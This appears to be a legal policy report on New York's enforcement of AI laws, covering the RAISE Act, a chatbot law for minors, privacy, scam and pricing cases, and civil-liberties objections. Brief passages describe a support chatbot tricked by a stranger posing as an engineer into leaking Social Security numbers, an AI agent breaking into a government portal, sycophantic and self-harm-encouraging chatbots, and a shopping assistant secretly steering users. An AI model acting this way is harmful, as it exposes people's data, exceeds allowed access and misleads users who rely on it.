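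As with the RAISE Act, the total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations. For a chatbot that told 1,000 unverified users it loved them, the maximum would be $25 million if each user counted as a violation and $25,000 if the feature counted as one. The definition of an unsafe feature gives some support to the lower figure, because it refers to "design features" and not to individual messages. But the law forbids providing those features "to a covered user", which suggests counting by user. It is also uncertain whether one stray output would prove that a chatbot has an unsafe feature, though the phrase "at any point" suggests that the attorney general would not need to show a pattern.

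A court can also order the company to destroy "unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data". In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had illegally collected from children. If a large AI company had trained its main model on children's answers to forbidden emotional questions, the attorney general could argue that the data was unlawfully obtained and that the model must be destroyed. A judge would probably hesitate to order a company to destroy a model that cost billions of dollars because of a small part of its training data, but the possibility still gives companies a strong reason to keep unverified users' conversations out of training.

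Companies can't use their terms of service to escape liability or shift it to users. A court must hold affiliated companies liable together if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. The law also defines a "responsible party", which includes an individual who controls a company's compliance, but never uses the term again. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, and it makes the position of executives uncertain.

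Injured users cannot sue under the 2026 law. An earlier version would have let them sue, with punitive damages available, but the Business Council objected that this created "unquantifiable litigation risk". Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, though families can report what happened on a complaints website that the office must run.

### The evidence of harm

Lawmakers argued for the bill mainly by citing the deaths of teenagers. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored both the bill and the RAISE Act, cited Adam Raine, whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his conversations with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Assembly then passed the bill unanimously. At the signing, LaCasse reported, Hochul read a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had confided in a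 chatbot but not in his parents, and said the chatbot had been "actively encouraging him to end his own life".

These accounts are grave, but no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused Raine's death. The New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* also cited settlements by Google and Character.AI, a company that makes chatbot characters, in several lawsuits over harm to minors. These settlements do not establish fault, since a company may settle just to avoid a trial. Chat records can show that a chatbot gave a child dangerous answers, but it is much harder to prove that the child would otherwise have lived, because suicide usually has several causes.

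Surveys show how many young people could be exposed. Yanes cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had ever used an AI companion, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. In a RAND study, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. These figures don't measure harm, and some of those young people may have received good advice. RAND's age range also includes adults, whom the law treats differently. Common Sense Media helped develop the bill, which is a reason to want other evidence but not to think its numbers are wrong.

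The case for the law is therefore much stronger for some clauses than for others. A chatbot that encourages self-harm or tells a child to keep secrets from adults is plainly dangerous, and children lose nothing if that is banned. The evidence that lawmakers cited shows much less about whether a chatbot's flattery, opinions or memories from the day before harm most of the children who encounter them. These features could plausibly create the attachment that makes dangerous advice persuasive, but deaths and usage figures can't separate the effect of a chatbot's warmth from the effect of its advice. Eight other states made related allegations against OpenAI in October, and evidence from that lawsuit may eventually help to separate the two.

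### The moratorium on chatbot toys

In November 2026, about a week after James announced the ASSET unit, Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on selling toys with AI chatbots (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026). The bill came from Senator Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, and Assemblymember Rebecca Kassay. Gounardes compared children's toys that incorporate chatbots to something out of *The Twilight Zone* (Route Fifty, *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York*, 2026).

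It is unclear whether the moratorium gives the attorney general the power to enforce it. James did not include it in her list of laws for the ASSET unit, but Hochul had not yet signed it at the time. Even if the moratorium names another agency or none, the attorney general could probably use section 63(12) against a shop or manufacturer that kept selling the toys. The unit can also investigate a toy more easily than a frontier model, because it can buy the toy.

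## Privacy, scams, advertising and support for other investigations

The ASSET unit can use privacy, consumer protection and advertising laws against almost any business in the state. For example, a furniture shop that uses AI to design its advertisements has no duties under the RAISE Act or the chatbot laws, but it still has to protect its customers' data, deal with them honestly, and disclose any AI-generated people in its advertisements.

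| Law | Who must obey it | Maximum penalty | An AI case it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD Act | Any business that holds private data about New Yorkers | $5,000 per violation for poor security; generally $20 per missed notice, up to $250,000 | A chatbot gives a stranger customers' Social Security numbers |
| Section 349 | Anyone doing business in New York | $5,000 per violation, plus refunds | A shopping assistant secretly favors sellers that pay it |
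| Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act | Businesses that create advertisements for what they sell | $1,000, then $5,000 | An advertisement shows an AI-generated customer without disclosing it |
| Intimate-image laws | Anyone, including private individuals | 364 days in jail; damages if the victim sues | A man posts a fake nude of a former girlfriend |

### Data security and breach notices

The SHIELD Act (Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security) of 2019 applies to any business that holds computerized private information about New Yorkers, such as Social Security numbers, fingerprints and medical records, even if the business is in another state. The business must protect this information with reasonable safeguards. If someone gains unauthorized access to it, the business must normally notify the people affected within thirty days of discovering the breach. It must also notify the attorney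 general, so James's office learns of these breaches directly, whereas RAISE Act incident reports go to DIGIT.

Suppose an online lender gives its support chatbot access to its loan applications. A stranger tells the chatbot that he is an engineer running a test, and it gives him the names and Social Security numbers of 2,000 New Yorkers. If the lender knowingly failed to notify those people, the penalty for that failure could reach $40,000.

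It is harder to judge whether the lender's safeguards were reasonable. The Act's examples of good practice include assessing the risks in software design and choosing service providers that can protect data, so the lender couldn't simply blame the company that supplied the chatbot. An investigator would ask whether anyone had tried to trick the chatbot before launch, and why it could read Social Security numbers. A small business isn't exempt, but it may scale its safeguards to its size.

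In 2024 the insurer GEICO agreed to pay New York $9.75 million after hackers used its online quoting tools to collect the driver's license numbers of about 116,000 New Yorkers. A chatbot with too much access to customer records creates a similar risk, although the GEICO case didn't involve AI.

Whoever holds the data must send notices of a data breach, even if the intruder is a developer's AI agent. If an OpenAI agent broke into a New York insurer's records, as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the insurer would have to send the notices. The state would probably need another law to take action against OpenAI.

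### Deceptive, unfair and abusive practices

Section 349 of the General Business Law has banned deceptive business practices since 1970. A company that advertised an AI tutor as "99% accurate" without testing it would be easy to sue under it. Since February 17, 2026, the attorney general has also been able to sue over unfair and abusive practices. Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues (2026), in *Businesses Beware*, called this the biggest change to the state's consumer law in half a century and advised companies to review how they use AI and algorithms. AI doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the change. When James announced it, she pointed to lending, debt collection and fees, according to Venable's *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation* (2025).

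New York General Business Law's amended *§ 349. Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026) calls a practice unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. A practice can be unfair even if the company didn't lie. Suppose a company sells a voice-cloning app, never checks whether its customers have permission to copy a voice, and keeps selling the app after learning that criminals use it to impersonate people's grandchildren. The app does what the company promised, so a deception case would be hard. An unfairness case looks stronger, particularly because the section covers injuries to people who aren't consumers of the product.

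A practice is abusive if, among other things, it takes unreasonable advantage of someone who reasonably relies on a business to act in their interests. An AI shopping assistant could meet this definition if it offers to find users the best deal but steers them toward sellers that pay a commission. Mentioning commissions deep in the terms of service might help the company defend against a claim of deception, but would probably help less against a claim of abusiveness.

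The attorney general must normally send the company a certified letter and give it five business days to explain why the office shouldn't sue. A company that complies with a federal rule covering the practice has a complete defense, but it couldn't claim that defense just because no federal rule covers shopping assistants. If the state wins, the judge can order the company to stop and to pay people back.

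People injured by deceptive practices can sue under section 349, but only the attorney general can use the section against unfair or abusive practices.

### AI performers in advertisements

Since June 9, 2026, the Synthetic Performer Disclosure Act has required a conspicuous disclosure in visual advertisements that feature a synthetic performer. Crowell's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026) defines a synthetic performer as a fabricated human likeness that does not depict a real person, and notes that the law covers companies anywhere whose advertisements reach New Yorkers. According to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), the duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone, so the furniture shop would owe the disclosure even if every claim about the sofa was true. But the shop must actually know that the performer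 is synthetic, so it might escape a penalty if its advertising agency had never told it.

McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law doesn't expressly let consumers sue, which suggests that the attorney general or another state body would enforce it. Consumers may instead try to sue under section 349, treating the missing disclosure as a deceptive practice, according to the National Law Review. That would work best when the fake person influences the purchase, as when an AI-generated "patient" praises a skin cream, and less well when an AI-generated family merely sits on a sofa in a furniture ad.

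The definition leaves out AI copies of real people, so the Act doesn't cover the fake celebrities who have appeared in advertisements for investment scams.

### Fake celebrities and investment scams

Pike County Courier's *AG James warns of investment scams using AI-manipulated videos* (2024) reports that James's office warned about these fakes in August 2024 after receiving multiple complaints. A later alert, which the Yonkers Times published as *Attorney General James Warns New Yorkers of Investment Scams on Meta Platforms*, explains how the scams work. An advertisement on Facebook or Instagram shows a public figure, such as Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, without permission. When people respond, the scammers move them to WhatsApp or Telegram, where supposed experts recommend a cheap stock or cryptocurrency. The scammers sell after the victims' purchases push up the price.

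In another version, a fake trading app shows the victim rising profits, and the scammers may pay out a little to build trust. When the victim tries to withdraw the rest, they demand a fee or tax first. One advertisement in the alert offered knowledge and profit with a "ChatGPT bot".

All of this was illegal before anyone used AI for it, and the difficulty is catching the people responsible. *Joint Investigation Disrupts Cryptocurrency Scam that Used Facebook Advertisements and Scam Websites* (Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, 2025) shows how much work that takes. The Department of Financial Services noticed a fake state license on a cryptocurrency site in October 2024, and investigators eventually identified more than 300 victims. Brooklyn prosecutors seized over 100 website addresses and $140,000 in cryptocurrency. James's office traced payments to an advertiser who was converting victims'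 bitcoin into Vietnamese currency to buy more Facebook advertisements, and obtained a court order freezing about $300,000. Meta shut more than 700 accounts.

That was a good result for such a case, but the scheme had cost victims more than $1 million in Brooklyn alone, so the seized money came to less than 14% of the estimated losses there. The agencies announced the seizure in June 2025, long before the ASSET unit existed, and their announcement doesn't mention AI.

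Expertise in AI would probably have made little difference. O'Leary can confirm that he never endorsed a scheme, but investigators still have to find out who paid for the advertisement and get to the money before it leaves the country. The unit might do more good by investigating businesses that supply the scammers, such as the voice-cloning company, because those businesses can be found and have something to lose. Criminal prosecutors can also act against the fakes directly. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, discussed the seizure of several sites in September 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites*.

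### Intimate images

New York's criminal law against sharing intimate images without consent has expressly covered digitally created or altered images since 2023. Victims can also sue for damages under the state's Civil Rights Law. District attorneys bring most of the criminal cases, so the ASSET unit will probably handle few disputes between former partners.

A company whose product makes nonconsensual sexual images is a more likely target. In January 2026, James was reviewing reports that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, had distributed such images, a spokesperson told Axios. Axios did not report a lawsuit.

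The criminal law is hard to apply to such a company because it requires an intent to harm the victim, and the company usually just wants subscribers. Section 349's ban on unfair practices may be easier to apply. A woman in a fake picture couldn't have avoided the injury by choosing a different product, since she never used this one. The company's best argument would be that her injury wasn't "substantial", a term the section borrows from federal law, where emotional harm alone doesn't usually count. The state could point to lost jobs and blackmail payments, and cite the Federal Trade Commission's 2015 case against the operator of a "revenge porn" site, in which the agency treated publishing such images as an unfair practice.

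### The Instacart inquiry

James's best-documented inquiry into a pricing algorithm began with a test of Instacart by Consumer Reports and two other groups. They found that some shoppers could pay up to 23% more for the same groceries because of Instacart's AI-enabled experiments. Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters that the average difference across shoppers was 7% for an identical list at the same store.

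On January 8, 2026, James demanded records from Instacart under the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which had taken effect two months earlier. If an algorithm sets a price using a customer's personal data, the business must display a notice saying so near the price. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, after a warning. Instacart replied that it complied with the law and that its tests had been random, had never relied on personal data, and had stopped in December. Yet some of its pages carried the notice, which James argued wasn't clear enough.

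Whether a random price test requires the notice may depend on how the website keeps track of test groups. Websites often use an account or device number to keep a shopper in the same group, so that the price of milk doesn't change whenever she reloads the page. The law counts data linked to a device as personal. Instacart could argue that the number only records her group and doesn't influence the price. The state could reply that the algorithm couldn't have chosen her price without it.

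To settle that, an investigator has to see how the software assigned shoppers to groups. James asked for this in her letter, according to Subscription Insider's *NY AG Demands Instacart Document "Price Experiments"* (2026). She demanded the dates of every experiment, the rules for selecting shoppers, any customer data involved and the effect on what people paid. She also asked for contracts with retailers and brands, and for screenshots of each step from the first price to the final payment.

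The company's deadline was January 29. Ten months later there was no public sign of a lawsuit or settlement. Meanwhile, DoorDash had agreed to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun its own investigation of surveillance pricing, according to Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up*.

James's office also helped write a stronger bill, which would largely ban companies from using shoppers' personal data to charge them different prices. Clark (2026) reported in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that the legislature passed it in 2026, but that as of November 19 Hochul had not decided whether to sign it. The Business Council, which had just launched a six-figure campaign against the bill, argues that its wording would also forbid some discounts. James's office disputes that. If Hochul signs the bill, investigators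 will have to prove how a company set its prices, not just what its website disclosed, so the technical records will matter even more.

### What technical help involves

The announcement of the unit did not describe the technical help it would give other bureaus, but the example of the lender's data-leaking chatbot suggests what that help might involve.

The office would need to preserve evidence urgently because companies routinely delete logs and update their models. The version that leaked the data in March may be gone by June. The office would tell the lender to keep the conversations, the exact version of the model, the instructions the lender had given it, and the record of which files it opened. The office would also need to send a letter to the model's supplier, which may hold some of this evidence.

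Investigators would then test the chatbot, preferably on a copy with invented customer data. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a screenshot shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. If the stranger's trick worked three times in 1,000 attempts, a thief whose script made 1,000 attempts an hour would succeed about three times an hour, even though the lender might call the failure rare.

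The access records would show whose applications the chatbot had opened, and therefore whom the lender had to notify. The training records would show whether the lender had used old applications to train the model. If it had, the model might repeat parts of them even after the lender disconnected it from the database.

The bureau that knows the relevant law would presumably keep the case. If an employer's AI hiring tool seemed to reject older applicants, lawyers in the Civil Rights Bureau would know what counts as discrimination. The ASSET unit could help them question the engineers who built the tool and test it with pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's age.

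This arrangement means that each bureau doesn't need to hire its own AI specialist, but a small team could easily become a bottleneck. If a large developer reported a serious incident, the Civil Rights Bureau might have to wait for help. Plenty of the office's work needs no AI expertise, though. In the week it announced the unit, for example, the office also sued over alleged forced labor at a former Holiday Inn in Rochester, according to *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026).

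### Which cases are likely to come first

New York has roughly two million businesses, counting the self-employed, and section 349 applies to nearly all of them. If only 1% used AI with customers, about 20,000 businesses would be possible defendants, while the attorney general can seek RAISE Act penalties against only a handful of companies. Most of the 20,000 would be too small to justify a major investigation. But customers can see many of the problems for themselves, and the general laws are already in force. The Instacart inquiry began almost a year before the RAISE Act takes effect.

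The attorney general's office could still bring an early case under the RAISE Act if a large developer has no safety framework on its website in January, since anyone could spot that. But these companies have had since March to prepare, and a warning from the office would probably get a developer to publish a missing framework. A dispute over whether a company followed its own framework would take much longer to investigate.

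The first lawsuit to benefit from the unit's expertise will therefore probably be a consumer or data-security case against a company that has never trained a frontier model. Another bureau could bring the case, so the public may not notice the unit's part in it.

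## Civil-liberties objections and the replies

Most civil-liberties criticism concerns the laws the ASSET unit will enforce, or similar bills. Closing the unit would not address objections to the laws, because the attorney general would still enforce them. Reclaim The Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship and surveillance, criticized the unit itself in November 2026.

Press reports on the unit don't list two controversial state laws among those it will enforce. The SAFE for Kids Act restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. The Stop Hiding Hate Act of 2024 requires large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they handle hate speech and disinformation. X, Elon Musk's social network, sued over it in June 2025. On the evidence so far, the unit has no special role in policing hate speech or checking ages on social media, but James's office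 enforces both laws, and the unit could lend its expertise to either kind of case. Criticism of the SAFE for Kids Act's age checks is also relevant to the unit's work, because the 2026 chatbot law takes its age checks from that act.

### Age checks and anonymity

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) told James's office in comments on the SAFE for Kids Act that age-verification requirements are incompatible with everyone's privacy and free expression. The argument is most persuasive for adults. A woman who would ask a chatbot about her violent husband anonymously might not ask if she first had to show her face or a passport. Age checks can also create sensitive records that hackers want to steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled appeals over age checks.

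The chatbot law partly addresses this objection. A company has to check ages only if it offers the features the law calls unsafe, so the woman could use a version without them and remain anonymous. *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC (Electronic Privacy Information Center), proposed a similar arrangement for social media, with restricted features off by default and an age check only when a user asks to turn them on. At least some privacy advocates therefore regard this design as an improvement.

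Adults who stay anonymous would still have to accept a chatbot designed to be safe for children. It couldn't offer an opinion or use personal details they had shared the day before. A company that didn't want to run two versions might also check every user's age. The law permits that, so the effect on anonymity will depend partly on which option companies find cheaper.

The risk of leaks depends on what companies keep. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) requires immediate deletion of information collected for an age check. The rule applies no matter who holds the information, so it should cover contractors too. A thief could still intercept a passport photo during the check, but no stored photos should remain to be stolen afterward.

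However, the law lets companies keep what another law or regulation requires. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* explains that the final rules, published in July 2026, require platforms to keep certain records for at least five years, including the fact that they tried to check a user, the method that worked, the date and the user's age status. It isn't clear whether this duty will extend to chatbot companies. If it does, an entry such as "adult, confirmed by email, March 3" would be much less dangerous if stolen than a passport photo, but it would still be a lasting record of a check that users may think left none.

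The chatbot law requires a method that either avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous, but only while the relevant regulations are not in effect. The SAFE for Kids rules take effect on January 25, 2027, so this requirement may never apply if the chatbot law starts in June, as the attorney general's office has announced. The SAFE rules guarantee at least one method without a government ID, but Inside Privacy describes no guarantee of anonymity.

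Age checks can reveal a good deal about a person even without an ID. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes three permitted approaches: estimating age from something like a selfie or voice recording, inferring it from information such as a validated email address, or verifying it against an official document. In *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026), an executive at Verifymy, an age-checking company, explains that the email method can work by finding where someone has used the address before, perhaps with a mortgage lender or a utility. The checker can therefore connect the address with the person's finances without reading their email. An adult with no mortgage, credit card or utility account might fail the check and have to send a selfie.

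More accurate checks may need more personal data. The rules let a certified method mistake up to 1% of children aged 8 to 13 for adults, and up to 15% of 17-year-olds. The state could reduce the number of 17-year-olds who pass as adults by requiring documents, but adults would then have to give up more privacy.

Hughes (2026), in *New NYS law aims to block kids from personalized social media feeds*, reported that the state's main safeguards require platforms to use as little data as they can to confirm a user's age and bar them from using it for anything else. James said then that the rules would ensure that technology companies were "doing their part to keep kids safe". She also mentioned privacy when she announced the ASSET unit, and her office's weekly newsletter listed data privacy first among the unit's subjects. These statements don't show whether she would sue a company that kept passport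 photos it should have deleted. Winecoff (2026), in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, identified accountability when age checks fail as one of the harder questions policymakers still have to answer.

### Court rulings on age checks

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The majority in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* reasoned that a state may keep sexual material from children and that adults have no constitutional right to avoid an age check for it. That reasoning helps New York defend the chatbot law's clause on sexually explicit material. It helps less with the clauses on opinions and memory, because a child can lawfully hear an opinion from almost anyone else.

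Some appeals courts have accepted restrictions well beyond pornography. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis attacked the ruling as moral panic and said the judges had ignored evidence of a more complicated picture. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand, but held that it was too early to rule on the law's age checks. Neither decision binds federal judges in New York.

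In August 2025, however, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a Mississippi law requiring age checks for social media accounts was probably unconstitutional, although he agreed to leave it in force while the case continued. None of these cases concerned chatbots.

NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued in November 2026 to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, arguing that it violates the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The state says the rules give parents a say in whether platforms can use the restricted features for their children, as *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the state is overriding families, but it doesn't help adults who want to stay anonymous.

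If NetChoice won and the SAFE rules were blocked, the chatbot law's temporary standards would apply, including the choice between a method without ID and one that preserves anonymity. The victory would therefore end age checks for chatbots only if a court applied the same constitutional reasoning to the chatbot law.

### Vague terms and lawful speech

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly when the law restricts speech. The Business Council of New York State illustrated the difficulty in its memo against the chatbot bill with an AI tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The remark is phrased as a personal opinion and might also be flattery, but many human teachers would say the same thing.

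The Business Council also objected that the bill had no exemption for educational software. It argued that if companies withdrew their AI tutors, pupils whose families can't afford a private tutor would lose most. It also complained that the bill gave companies acting in good faith no chance to fix a mistake before facing penalties.

The memo criticized an earlier version of the bill, so some of its complaints are out of date. For example, the final text doesn't ban a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me". But the tutor example still applies, and the final text has neither an exemption for schools nor a period for correcting mistakes. A tutor that can discuss only algebra might qualify as a research or technical tool, but one that can also discuss the pupil's weekend would not.

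The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argues more broadly that using a chatbot is protected speech because the user chooses words to express thoughts or seek information. FIRE was criticizing a different New York bill, S 5668, which would require every user to verify their age and would fine companies for "misleading" or "harmful" replies that led to harm. FIRE also called S 5668 a disguised misinformation law, but that objection doesn't apply to the signed chatbot law, which has no general penalty for misleading replies.

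Suppose an adult who has not passed an age check asks a chatbot which of two novels is better. The chatbot may report what critics have written about each, but it may not answer as if it had a preference. She can still get the information, so this restricts the form of the answer more than its content. Even so, the state would have to explain why an adult should prove her age before a chatbot can say it prefers one of the novels.

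The drug clause could lead companies to withhold useful information, because it covers output that merely "facilitates" unlawful drug use. A teenager who has already bought a pill might ask how to test it for fentanyl. A good answer could save his life, but a company's lawyer might worry that it makes taking the pill easier. The attorney general would be very unlikely to sue over such an answer, but a cautious company might block it anyway.

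The law's definition of deception is also broad. An output is "deceptive as to minors" if it tends to deceive them, including "credulous and unthinking minors". A talking dragon in a game might convince a six-year-old, but not a 16-year-old, that it was alive. But New York judges have used similar language in consumer-fraud cases for decades, and have considered gullible customers as well as careful ones. Companies can look to those cases for guidance, although few will involve similar facts.

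Supporters can reply that the bill's purpose is clear. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on the bill, describes the target as features that simulate companionship through personification, emotional engagement and user data. A judge who read the vague words in light of that purpose might find a tutor's praise harmless. But the clauses on opinions and flattery don't mention companionship, so a company couldn't rely on that reading.

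AI companies recognize some kinds of flattery as a fault. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. A company that can detect this problem well enough to withdraw an update over it can't claim that the word is meaningless. The dispute is about milder cases, such as "great question", and a law can be valid even if some borderline cases are hard to decide.

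The vagueness objection is therefore sound for everyday praise and opinions but weaker for chatbots that tell lonely children they love them. James could fix much of the problem with rules that give examples of permitted praise. Until then, companies may well choose the blandest wording. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states during the 2026 legislative sessions, and a company operating in several states might apply the strictest definition everywhere.

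### Confidential reports that officials can share

The RAISE Act keeps incident reports from the public but lets DIGIT send them to other government bodies. This raises a civil-liberties problem because a report might describe a user as well as a model. If a developer reported that a model had helped a customer make a pathogen, and quoted the customer's conversations, DIGIT could pass the report to the police. The police might then investigate people who had only discussed the subject with the customer, and those people might never learn that the report existed.

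The Act contains few protections against this. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets DIGIT weigh risks such as the loss of trade secrets before it shares a report, but does not mention users' privacy or limit what the recipient may do with the report. The phrase "governmental entities" is broad and could include federal agencies and officials in other states, whose public-records laws may differ from New York's.

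The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 shows that lawmakers could have written narrower rules. That law also exempts companies' reports from public-records requests, but it limits what the government can use them for and requires agencies to protect personal information.

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed report might explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a company that expected its report to become public might write as little as possible. But sharing information can be just as important. If a model is attacking hospitals, DIGIT has to be able to tell the people who protect them, and the legislature wrote in the Act that timely reports help public authorities respond to new risks.

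These arguments justify withholding technical details for a while, but not withholding everything forever. The annual summary that begins in 2028 may contain little about any one incident. DIGIT could make more information public without new legislation, because the Act lets it consider requiring developers to publish information after a critical safety incident. A short public account, with users' identities and dangerous details removed, would let outsiders judge whether the developer and the state had responded well.

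The law provides for the secrecy, but the threat to users depends on what developers put in their reports and where DIGIT sends them. Incident reports don't have to identify anyone, so DIGIT could reduce the danger by telling developers to leave out names and conversations unless officials need them to prevent harm.

### Who can widen the rules, and who is exempt

James's office helped write the chatbot law, will enforce it and can add to its list of unsafe features. The Business Council objected that the power to expand the list had "no legislative guardrails", so companies could never be sure that a product legal today would still be legal next year.

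The Business Council overstates its case. The law allows only additions that simulate companionship or deceive minors. Under New York's ordinary rulemaking procedure, an agency must also normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and stay within the powers the legislature gave it. Judges sometimes enforce that last limit, as in 2014, when the state's highest court struck down New York City's restriction on large sugary drinks because the city's health board had exceeded its authority.

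The SAFE for Kids Act gives some idea of how the office uses such power. Hochul signed it in June 2024. James's office proposed detailed rules in September 2025, took comments from groups including EPIC, and published the final version in July 2026. The process was slow and public, which should reassure anyone who expects overnight bans. But the office had wide discretion in interpreting the law. For example, it chose to cover platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on personalized feeds. People who object to that threshold can comment or sue, but the legislature doesn't vote on it.

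DIGIT's power to add reporting and publication requirements is less certain because the RAISE Act says only that DIGIT "may consider" them. A developer could argue that this wording doesn't let DIGIT impose them. DIGIT would answer that the power would be pointless if it could only consider new rules. The power concerns information from developers, so DIGIT couldn't easily use it to demand information about private citizens.

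The exemption for the Empire AI research consortium looks more like a double standard. If Empire AI trained a frontier model, it would not have to publish a report on it or tell DIGIT about a fatal loss of control, though a private start-up that trained the same model would have to do both. The Act gives no reason for the difference.

At present the exemption may make little practical difference. With a thousand chips of the speed used in the earlier example, Empire AI would need more than three years to train a model above the Act's threshold. Even without the exemption, it would probably have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer. But the state could buy more chips. The incident-reporting duty would be almost no burden on the consortium, and hospitals and universities usually have to report fatal accidents to regulators even if they do useful research.

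The chatbot law probably leaves out government too, since it defines operators as people and businesses. If a state agency built its own chatbot and offered it to teenagers, the law might not apply. If the agency bought the chatbot instead, the company that supplied it could still be an operator.

### Discrimination by automated decisions

The New York Civil Liberties Union has the opposite complaint. Its *Testimony on Consumer Protection and Safety Relating to the Use of AI* argues that businesses and government agencies use automated systems to help make decisions about people's jobs, homes, credit and health care without "even the most basic legal protections". Almost everyone applies for a job or an apartment at some point, while many New Yorkers will never talk to an AI companion and a catastrophe may never happen.

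The RAISE Act does almost nothing about this problem. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected 10,000 older applicants, nobody would be killed or physically injured, and the tool probably wouldn't be a frontier model. The chatbot laws don't help either, because the applicants may never have talked to the tool. The list of laws that Fox-Sowell reported for the unit also doesn't include one on discrimination.

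New York law already limits some automated decisions, so the NYCLU goes too far if it means that they have no legal limits. New York's Human Rights Law forbids discrimination in employment, housing and credit whether a person or a program makes the decision, and James's Civil Rights Bureau can enforce it. New York City also requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to notify applicants. In 2024 the Department of Financial Services told insurers to test their AI systems for unfair discrimination. The NYCLU offers that guidance and two bills, the Digital Fairness Act and the Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act, as models for the legislature.

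Discrimination by software is hard to detect. A parent can save a screenshot of a chatbot's dangerous advice, but a 58-year-old who gets a rejection email can't see that the software favored younger applicants. She may not even know that software screened her résumé. The NYCLU therefore wants businesses and agencies to notify people about automated decisions, give them a way to contest the results, and commission impartial assessments of the systems.

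Even good disclosure rules need enforcement, and in December 2025 the state comptroller's office concluded that New York City had enforced its hiring-tool law ineffectively. With the ASSET unit's help, the Civil Rights Bureau could investigate hiring tools under existing law, without waiting for the legislature to pass the NYCLU's bills.

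## Whether Washington or the courts can stop enforcement

President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to limit state regulation of AI, but as of early December 2026 nothing it had done would prevent New York from enforcing the RAISE Act on January 1. Congress could still override the Act by passing a bill that has not been formally introduced, and a court could still strike it down, though nobody appears to have filed a lawsuit.

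Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an executive order can't do this on its own, because it is the president's instruction to federal agencies, not a law passed by Congress. Congress can override a state law by statute. A federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. A court can also block a state law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. The text of Trump's December 2025 order does not ban states from enforcing their AI laws, although Fox-Sowell described it as doing so.

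### The December 2025 order

Trump signed the order eight days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The text in the Federal Register (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and gives federal agencies five main jobs:

- The Justice Department must set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
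- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce must deny states with listed laws some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
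- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

An FCC standard would be the most direct threat to the RAISE Act, which consists mostly of reporting and disclosure requirements. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, which does not seem to cover safety reports from AI developers. New York also won a similar dispute in 2024, when the federal appeals court in Manhattan upheld the state's law on cheap broadband for poor households. The court rejected the industry's argument that the FCC's light regulation of broadband prevented states from going further.

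The FCC's deadline runs from when Commerce publishes its list, which was due on March 11, 2026, and was still unpublished in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

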